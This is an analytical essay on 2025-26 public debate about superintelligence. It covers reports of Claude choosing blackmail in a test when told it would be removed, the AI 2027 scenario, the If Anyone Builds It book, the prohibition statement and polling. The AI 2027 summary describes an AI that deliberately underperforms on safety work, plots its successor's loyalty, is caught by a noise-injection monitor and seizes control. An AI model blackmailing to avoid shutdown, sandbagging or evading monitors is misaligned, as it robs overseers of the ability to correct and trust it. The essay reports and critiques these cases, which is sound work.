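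This shows that the model could choose blackmail when it had few alternatives. It is little evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary use, where it could object or ask for help and would rarely come across gossip it could use this way.

The headlines were blunter, and those collected by Fortune (2025) included "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail". The BBC headlined its report *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, which leaves out that the removal was fictional, though it wrote in the article that the system was only "sometimes" willing to take extreme actions. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) connected the results to warnings that researchers had made for years. In June, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from several companies, so the behaviour was not unique to Claude, but it cautioned that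 these scenarios were also artificial and limited the models' choices.

Fortune asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being so open. Anthropic had launched the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier ones. It still got the alarming headlines because it had looked for bad behaviour and published what it found, whereas a company that tested less would have had fewer findings to explain.

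### Promises, warnings and trust

A prediction of superintelligence is harder to dismiss when it comes from people with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on building it than when it comes from a philosopher, even for someone who suspects those people of exaggerating. The $100 million pay offers probably helped to make the goal seem real, because readers could understand that sum without knowing what a scaling law is.

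The companies had also not asked anyone outside whether they should pursue superintelligence. Suleyman opened his essay by asking what kind of AI the world wants, then announced which kind he would build. Altman wanted the world to start a conversation about the limits on AI, but his essay began by declaring that the takeoff was under way.

The companies' own warnings may be the most unsettling part, since anyone who believes their leaders about the technology's power has some reason to believe them about its dangers. Altman listed alignment as a problem still to solve. Suleyman wrote that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee that superintelligence is safe. In the same month as the blackmail reports, Dario Amodei of Anthropic forecast heavy losses of entry-level office jobs.

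Surveys find little trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's polling, 31% of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some" to do so in 2025, and 27% in 2026. The drop is small, and trust in 2026 was still slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, though, trust fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covers every business that uses AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of companies such as their bank rather than AI developers such as OpenAI.

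CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also accepted the motives that the companies emphasize, such as advancing science and medicine and making everyday tasks easier. Public suspicion of the companies may come as much from layoffs, or from the industry's spending on elections, as from what Altman wrote on his blog.

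Neither the two surveys nor the four long-running series on general attitudes isolate the effect of the companies' statements about superintelligence. A pollster could measure it by showing the statements to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and comparing their answers with the other half's. Zuckerberg's public letter and Microsoft's new team came too late to have caused the clear part of the rise in YouGov's series, but Altman's two essays, Stargate and the blackmail headlines came early enough to have contributed.

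## AI 2027 and forecasts of near-term superintelligence

On 3 April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a story of about fifty pages describing what might happen if a company built superintelligence by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* quotes Altman, who had written three months earlier that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence, in its introduction. It came out with five technical supplements, which SHRM, a human-resources association, lists under the same date.

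The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 after a public falling-out. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a forecast that anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. He wrote AI 2027 with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two younger researchers, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it more fun to read.

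### How the story goes

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which is a few months ahead of its rivals and builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. The scenario expresses this speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that in one week OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability, as it would in a week and a half without AI.

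| Date in the story | Newest system | Multiplier | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Routine coding, under careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Design and run experiments almost as well as top human experts |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Write code better than any human, with 200,000 copies at work |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | 10 | Most of the research, so that few humans still contribute |
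| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | All AI research better than any human |

Each system does more of the work that produces the next one, so the gains compound. But the multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes total progress only about (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast as normal.

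Meanwhile, the Chinese government begins merging the country's AI projects, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. After that, anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to answer the objection that China is two months behind.

Slowing down would be wise, because nobody at OpenBrain can set an AI's goals directly. The company rewards its systems for succeeding at difficult tasks and adds some training in honesty, but it can reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer. Kokotajlo explained the problem to the columnist Ross Douthat by comparing the AI to a call center worker who seems to want to solve your problem but may care more about whatever his pay depends on. Agent-4 learns to succeed and to look honest, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself rather than the company.

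In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-3 monitors its successor, Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Agent-4 was deliberately doing that work badly. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

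At this point the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the company presses on and humans lose control, while in the "slowdown" ending humans keep control. The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then added a more hopeful alternative. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander summarised the group's view that misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Even if the AI did what its makers wanted, power would by default go to a few dozen tech oligarchs and government officials.

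Until the leak, the public in "AI 2027" is angry about the threat to their jobs and does not know about the catastrophic risk. Ten thousand people march against AI in Washington in late 2026, and by July 2027 only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain.

### Did the authors believe it?

*AI 2027* is partly a forecast, which assigns probabilities to what might happen, and partly a scenario, which follows a single path. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that at each point the group had written down its best guess at what would happen next.

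A long chain of likely steps is still unlikely as a whole. If a story has twenty steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific possibility is valuable even when it is improbable.

The year in the title of AI 2027 was the one its authors considered most likely for the event they forecast. The median, the year by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, can be later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and each later year 10% until the total reaches 100%. Her most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030.

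Shocks that could delay AI are one reason for the gap. In a post a few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project imagined a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass unrest. A story made of likely events would include none of the three, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI accelerates rapidly, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030. Alexander's answer to whether they really thought things would move this fast was "Sort of no", and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. He admitted that they kept 2027 partly because it would have been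 annoying to change.

AI 2027 disclosed doubts about its forecast at the start, but the title circulated without them. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that their median timelines had been somewhat longer than the title suggested.

### Who heard about it

By the group's own count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Members of the team spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a Lawfare podcast episode from 15 April, mentioned in its introduction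 how much attention the report was already getting.

The *Times* gave it a much bigger platform on 15 May, with Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The headline on the transcript promised "Total A.I. Domination" in 2027. Kokotajlo said early in the conversation that he would now guess 2028. ("That's an extra year of human civilization," Douthat replied, "which is very exciting.")

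Vance spoke with Douthat later that month, when both men were in Rome for the new pope's inaugural Mass, according to Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025). The episode guide for The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat* lists a segment on whether AI will take jobs and another on what worries Vance about AI. He reportedly said he had read *AI 2027*. If so, the story had reached the top of the American government within two months, but that doesn't show it changed anything there. Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in February, and a story about a race with China could make a politician more determined to win it.

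80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, then turned the scenario into a video. When it interviewed Kokotajlo on its podcast in September, it included the video in the episode and told listeners who already knew the story to skip ahead 36 minutes. The half-hour video was more likely to reach people who would never read fifty pages about algorithms.

These audiences were large for a document about AI safety but small compared with the public. Even if the website's first million visitors had all been American adults, they would have been fewer than one in 250 American adults, and some may have closed the page after a paragraph. There is much better evidence that journalists, officials and AI researchers took up AI 2027 than that it affected ordinary voters. YouGov recorded a rise in negative answers that spring, but the timing alone is not enough to show that AI 2027 contributed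 to it.

### Why a story travelled

The group released the technical supplements to AI 2027 on the same day as the story, but hardly anyone outside the field discussed them. Douthat asked about robot plumbers, the arms race and what goals the AIs would have. Nobody has tested why the story drew so much more attention than the supplements, but several explanations seem plausible.

AI 2027 attached dates to its predictions, which made an abstract danger newsworthy and let critics say exactly where they disagreed. It offered prizes for rival scenarios and took bets. One sceptic wagered $100 that no AI would reach its superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority would be hard to bet on in this way, because it made no dated prediction.

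AI 2027 also drew attention because of who wrote it. Kokotajlo could speak about OpenAI as a former employee, and Alexander, who already had a large readership, said he hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. The premise was harder to dismiss because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. A vivid scenario also may not hold people's attention for long. Douthat said that reading AI 2027 gave him about two hours of dark thoughts before his attention turned to tariffs, the papal succession and his children. This is one columnist's experience, but it shows how a person can take a warning seriously without making it a higher priority.

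### The critics

Some of the sharpest criticism of AI 2027 concerned the growth curve used to forecast its dates. METR, a research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. It had found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. AI 2027's timeline model gave heavy weight to the possibility that the doublings would keep getting faster.

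Suppose the length of the tasks AI can do doubles in the next six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings would then take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the curve reaches infinity in five years whether today's AI can do an hour's work or a second's. Peter Johnson, a critic on Reddit and LessWrong, complained that on these assumptions even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years.

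The authors conceded that this part of the model was "quick-and-dirty" and that they should have been clearer about how much depended on it. They still thought the acceleration was a real possibility, and said they had relied more on a second method, which estimates the gaps between benchmark tests and real work. In July 2025 their corrections pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. In December they replaced a graph on the website because they had drawn its curve incorrectly. Johnson's objection was a good one, but it weakens the case for the precise dates more than the general idea that AI could speed up AI research.

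Others doubted that the speedup could be so large. AI 2027 estimates that humans working alone would need about a century to reach full superintelligence, and that AI could cut this to roughly a year. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI did 90% of the research a hundred times faster but left the other 10% unchanged, the whole would go only about nine times faster (1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100)). In a reply endorsed by the group behind the forecast, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that an AI better than humans at every research task would leave no slow human part. But he granted that experiments might still have to wait for computing power, which seems to be the central issue.

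Critics also objected to how AI 2027 depicts the race. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought AI 2027 underestimated China's chances of catching up. The commentator Max Harms expected several companies to compete closely instead of one pulling ahead. Its authors replied that most industries have a leader, and that when progress is fast enough, even a lead of a few months becomes a big difference in ability.

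A story about a race could also encourage one, since an official who reads that Chinese spies will steal the best model may decide that his own country should hurry. AI 2027 states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its authors prefer the slowdown to the race, but readers may not take the same lesson from it. In the story, China has strong reasons to want a treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere.

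The scenario might also help AI companies raise money. Anyone who believes that the first company to automate research will leave the others behind has a reason to invest in the leader, and in the story the American stock market rises by 30% in 2026. One member of the project, Jonas Vollmer, also worked for a venture fund that had invested early in Anthropic, as Alexander mentioned when he introduced the team. However, the leading company's best AI also conspires against it in the story, which few investors would find appealing. OpenAI and its partners had already announced their $500 billion plan for data centers in January, so the largest investors were evidently willing to invest without *AI 2027*.

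### How the forecast has fared

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on what they could measure was roughly 65% as fast as in their scenario.

The predictions in AI 2027 varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The leading American companies were also closer together than predicted, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine.

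The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category and reported the lower number. They deserve credit for this, although they were still grading themselves on measures they had chosen.

A more serious limitation is that the predictions for 2025 barely test the scenario's frightening claims. *AI 2027* based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and warned that its uncertainty grew substantially after that. Someone could expect steady improvement in coding and still reject the intelligence explosion. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's results added that predictions about benchmarks and revenue can be graded, but the claims about alignment can't, at least until something goes badly wrong. The post *My AI Predictions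 for 2027* predicts instead that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

The AI 2027 team lengthened its timelines during 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then shortened his, moving his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it to write code. By August, in AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

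They also recorded some clear misses. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects in mid-2026 as it does in the story. Their biggest error was expecting public concern to show up in polls well before the story's October 2027 leak, after which 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The survey they used to track the issue's salience showed no progress. They still think AI is much more salient than it was a year ago, and wonder whether they picked the wrong measure.

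## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, literally everyone will die, so they reject the ending of *AI 2027* in which humans keep control.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of which Soares is president. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he started out trying to build AGI himself, then came to think that he might not be able to control it. MIRI did mostly technical research until about 2022, when it turned to warning people. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. The book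 is a little more hopeful, because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people could still decide not to.

### The argument, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares argue as follows:

1. Engineers grow modern AI by training it; they don't design it piece by piece.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that the makers intend.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would use the resources that humans need.
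4. Humans would lose the conflict.
5. So everyone, everywhere, must stop trying to build one.

Few people in the field dispute that AI is grown. A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can look for the line that causes it. An AI model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, which a training process adjusts until the model performs well, and researchers can't tell what most of them do. When a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", its developers couldn't simply open the model and cut out the fault. Developers can give a chatbot new instructions or train it further, and this often works, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed a fault or only hidden it.

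The claim about goals is much more controversial. Systems that pursue goals do better at many tasks, so training favours them, but systems with many different goals can earn the same high score. The book compares this with evolution. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sugar because it supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that taste of sugar and supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence grown this way would have the same goals as people.

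Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, consider the book the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, and say its title leads readers to expect a book full of evidence. Today's chatbots mostly do what people ask, which seems to be evidence that training works. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that good behaviour from a weak system reveals little, because a system that wanted something else would also have reason to behave while people could still switch it off. In their view, humanity would discover what the system wanted only once it was too strong to correct, and would get no second attempt.

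That is a good reason for caution, but it also makes the claim hard to test. If good behaviour doesn't count against it, a sceptic can point to few observations that could change the authors' minds. Clara Collier makes a similar complaint in *More Was Possible*, calling the pair "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that new evidence doesn't change their views. The blackmail experiments on Claude give the authors some support, since nobody at Anthropic set out to train a blackmailer. But one bad choice in a contrived test doesn't show that a model has a settled goal that conflicts with human survival.

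The superintelligence in the next step seeks energy and materials for some purpose of its own, not out of hatred, and people need the same things. One objection is that sparing humanity would take very little of what the AI could use. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect energy in space might leave us our share and lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with no concern for people has no reason to give up even a tiny amount for them. The disagreement is therefore again about training. If training left an AI with a trace of kindness, some humans might survive, though perhaps not in charge.

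*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Stockfish, a chess program, to explain why humans would lose to a superintelligence. An amateur can't predict Stockfish's moves (if she could, she would play as well as it does), but she can safely predict that it will beat her. The book also tells a story of one possible extinction, without claiming that the details are right. Steven Levy of *Wired* found such scenarios "too bizarre to be true", though he couldn't be sure they were wrong. A weakness of the chess comparison is that both players start with the same pieces. A superintelligence would start without factories, armies or hands, and a master can beat Stockfish if it has to play without its queen. The book predicts that a superintelligence would make up the difference by earning money, breaking into computers and persuading or paying people to help. I think the right questions about this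 step are how long that would take and whether anybody would notice in time, which the chess comparison doesn't address.

Ian Leslie of *The Observer* doubted both that superintelligence is imminent and that it would probably destroy us. The book's argument, like its title, is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so only the second doubt challenges it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide halt because, it argues, a single builder anywhere would be enough to kill everyone. The halt might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Levy thought this remedy even less likely than the catastrophe. MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book and later a fuller agreement, with posts on limits to computing power, enforcement and historical coalitions, as MIRI (2025) describes. These documents explain what governments could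 agree to, but they can't show that governments would agree. Seven months before the book came out, the United States had refused to sign even the mild declaration in Paris.

A reader can reject the book's title and still accept much of its policy. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to each of the three disputed claims (about goals, resources and conflict), assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. The chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence is then 0.8³, or about 51%. If she gives each claim 50%, the chance is 12.5%. Neither figure is high enough to justify "everyone dies", but most people would not board a plane with a 12.5% chance of crashing. The lower figure is also more than double the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, though that survey question did not assume that anyone would build superintelligence.

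Yudkowsky's forecasting record doesn't help his case. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The book cites dangers that people wrongly played down, including leaded petrol and Chornobyl, and Shariatmadari responds with predicted disasters that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse and the Y2K bug. He still urges readers to take the argument seriously, because someone who repeatedly predicts doom can be right and everyone has an incentive to disbelieve this warning.

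### The campaign

Campaigners against AI risk disagree about tone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the moderates want to stay on good terms with academia, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might turn against AI if somebody put the case clearly. Soares explained in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, his May 2025 announcement, that the aim was for public figures to start talking about extinction, so that people would no longer feel they had to discuss it in hushed tones.

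Much of the promotion aimed to increase pre-orders, which can lift a new book up the bestseller lists. MIRI offered buyers two online events, including a conversation between Soares and the popular blogger Tim Urban, and asked supporters to compete in designing advertisements. One supporter said pre-orders had reached about 5,000 by the time of a question session. On release day, MIRI posted discussion questions for reading groups and offered to help run the groups, possibly by providing copies of the book.

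It also collected endorsements from people with no obvious connection to the cause. They included the geneticist George Church, the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI center. Stephen Fry told readers of the British edition that he wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it, according to Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Whoopi Goldberg, the musician Grimes and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon also praised it. (Fry and Bannon went on to sign the October call to prohibit superintelligence.)

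Praise on a book cover is weak evidence that the book is right. MIRI chose whom to ask, and people who disliked the book had no reason to say so publicly. Some early readers found it compelling but not wholly convincing and preferred to say nothing in public. An endorser may not accept the thesis either. Schneier, who endorsed the book, had written in 2023 that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. The endorsements are better evidence that respectable people would now put their names to a book with this title, which MIRI cared about more.

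Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on CNN, ABC and Bannon's *War Room* within days of publication. NPR, CBS, *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's podcast also interviewed one or both of them. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that these appearances had drawn millions of views.

### How many copies it sold

The book entered the *New York Times* bestseller lists dated 5 October 2025 at number seven in combined print and e-book nonfiction. It entered at number eight in hardcover nonfiction, according to the Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). A week later it had dropped off the fifteen-book hardcover list, as LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) shows, and out of the top 25 at the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly*.

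Bestseller ranks only show how a book sold relative to other books that week. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025) ranked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* 13th in the same week that the *Times* ranked it eighth. The difference is mostly because five of the twelve books above it at *Publishers Weekly* were cookbooks or advice books, which the *Times* doesn't count as hardcover nonfiction.

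MIRI's year-end appeal gives no sales figure, but trade data give an upper limit. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) gives unit sales for the week ending 27 September from BookScan, which collects them from American booksellers. David McCullough's *History Matters* sold 5,988 copies that week and 15,205 in all, so it had sold 9,217 by the end of the previous week. It ranked ninth in that earlier week, four places above Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which therefore sold fewer than 9,217 copies. In the second week, their book sold fewer copies than the 25th-ranked book, which sold 3,694.

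Americans bought at most about 12,900 hardcover copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in its first two weeks, or one for every 20,000 adults. E-books, audiobooks, foreign sales and later purchases would raise the total. By comparison, Kamala Harris's campaign memoir sold 170,124 copies in its first week. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spent one week on the *Times* hardcover list, one place below *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's book about how phones harm teenagers, which was in its 78th week.

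MIRI didn't expect to make money from the book, and the costs of producing and promoting it far exceeded the income.

### The reviews

Stephen Marche wrote a scathing review in *The New York Times* three weeks before publication, comparing the book to a Scientology manual and reading it to being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten *AI 2027* for its authors, apparently had this review in mind when he complained in a post about a critic who thought the book never defined superintelligence, although it does so on page 4.

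In Britain, Tom Whipple, the science editor of *The Times*, found the book as gripping as a thriller and its claims credible, and hoped the authors were wrong. Shariatmadari recommended it in *The Guardian* to anyone who cares about the future, and Paul Wood called it important in *The Spectator*. Some Americans also liked it. Kevin Canfield praised its "powerful arguments" in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and *The New Yorker* put it among the best books of the year. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, carried the line "The scariest book of the year" with its headline.

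But nationality doesn't explain the split among reviewers. Gareth Watkins wrote in the *New Statesman*, a British magazine, that it was "not a serious book", and Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called the argument "fatally flawed" and preferred that the effort go into problems such as climate change. Reviewers also disagreed about the prose. Aron found it extremely readable, while Transformer's review, which was sympathetic to the warning, called the book a chore.

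The most important disagreement is over how far to discount the argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things are worrying, "but not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". Levy couldn't rule the catastrophe out. Both respectfully rejected the thesis that everyone will die, and a critic who holds either view still has a reason to want more caution from AI companies.

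### What the book changed

The book's clearest effect was on media coverage. In 2023, the one-sentence statement on extinction made news mainly because of who had signed it. In September 2025, book critics, television hosts and podcasters had to address the book's argument, in front of audiences who had not come for a discussion of AI.

MIRI claims more than this. It wrote in its appeal that journalists now routinely mention rogue superintelligence when they cover the industry, and that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable influence on their thinking. This may well be true, but MIRI was asking for money at the time, and it didn't name the members or say what they had done differently. It conceded that it was too early to judge the effect with confidence. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, did testify to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that autumn.

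Individual supporters gave about $1.8 million to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, and matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. That was 56% of the target but still MIRI's best result ever. The total is better evidence of support from people who already agreed with MIRI than of the book winning people over.

Too few people bought the book to move a national poll, since a one-point change requires more than 2.5 million American adults to change their answers. The interviews could have reached that many people, but view counts can count the same person more than once and include people who live outside the United States or were not persuaded. YouGov polled before and after publication, in August 2025 and January 2026, and found a clear increase only in the share expecting "very negative" effects from AI. The book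 may have contributed to that increase, but so may other events in those five months, and researchers who tested different messages about AI found that warnings of extinction did poorly. Isolating the book's effect would require giving it to a random half of a group of volunteers and questioning everyone again a few months later.

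## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, a much larger group, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is close to the book's main demand. They want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in". Neither condition would be enough on its own to lift the prohibition.

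### A ban on something nobody has built

In its 2023 letter, the institute asked for a six-month pause that would have immediately stopped work at the leading AI laboratories. The newly proposed prohibition has no end date, but it would cover only systems that don't exist yet. The preamble describes them as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Companies could still sell chatbots and develop AI for medicine.

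In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz places the demand between the pause letter and the 2023 sentence on extinction, which asked for no particular policy. Mowshowitz, who signed the new statement, thinks its loudest critics have little to fear from it, because most of them believe superintelligence is many years away and a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect anyone's work until superintelligence is close. This argument won't reassure people who agree with Altman that the takeoff has started, because they would expect the ban to apply soon.

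The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He was quoted in the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to 2026. The headline and Russell's description can both be accurate, because a rule against building something until it is safe works as a ban for as long as nobody knows how to make it safe.

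### Who signed, and who didn't

| Group | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| AI scientists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell |
| Nobel laureates outside AI | Daron Acemoğlu, Beatrice Fihn, John Mather, Frank Wilczek |
| Former security officials | Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser |
| Politicians | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman |
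| Conservative media figures | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Religious figures | The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI |
| Royalty | Prince Harry and Meghan, Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
| Entertainers | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am |
| Business | Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak |

Of the signatories, only the AI scientists have special knowledge of whether superintelligence can be made safe. The others matter more as evidence about public opinion, because few causes appeal to both Bannon and Rice. Some signatories had already supported earlier warnings about AI. Hinton and Bengio had signed the sentence on extinction, Wozniak had signed the pause letter (Fortune, 2023), and Bannon and Fry had praised the book. The clergy, the royals and the retired admiral did more to widen the coalition than these earlier supporters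 did.

The signatories also had different concerns. Fry objected to a power that people "could neither understand nor control", which is a concern about catastrophic risk. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children, turns people into "slop junkies" and makes a fortune from advertising, and said this was what big tech companies really meant by superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent most of these everyday harms.

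Reported signature counts vary because the number grew quickly. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700 at the launch, and Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000. By that evening the Future of Life Institute, which had invited the public to sign, had counted over 15,000. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 when he wrote his post, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000 in its newsletter. People could also sign through the campaign site Eko. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post from launch day, said that Eko seemed to check signatures less carefully and that the institute seemed to add Eko's signatures to its total. The large totals are therefore better evidence of attention than of expert support.

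Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the new statement, although all three had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023. Altman would have had to call for a ban on his own company's stated goal. The post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk should sign because each had said he would slow down if he could, or at least wished for more time.

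Amodei did sign a milder statement in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including chief scientists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not specify when the tools should be used.

### The institute's poll

The institute also published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll it had commissioned from the firm Bryson Gillette. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults, reached by text message and through an online panel, from 29 September to 5 October. The margin of error was 2.2 points. The interviews ended more than two weeks before the launch, so the poll doesn't measure reactions to the statement.

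Sixty-four percent of adults opposed developing "superhuman AI" under current conditions. That figure combines two answers reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*: 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous. The other adults who gave an opinion, 16% of the total, were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

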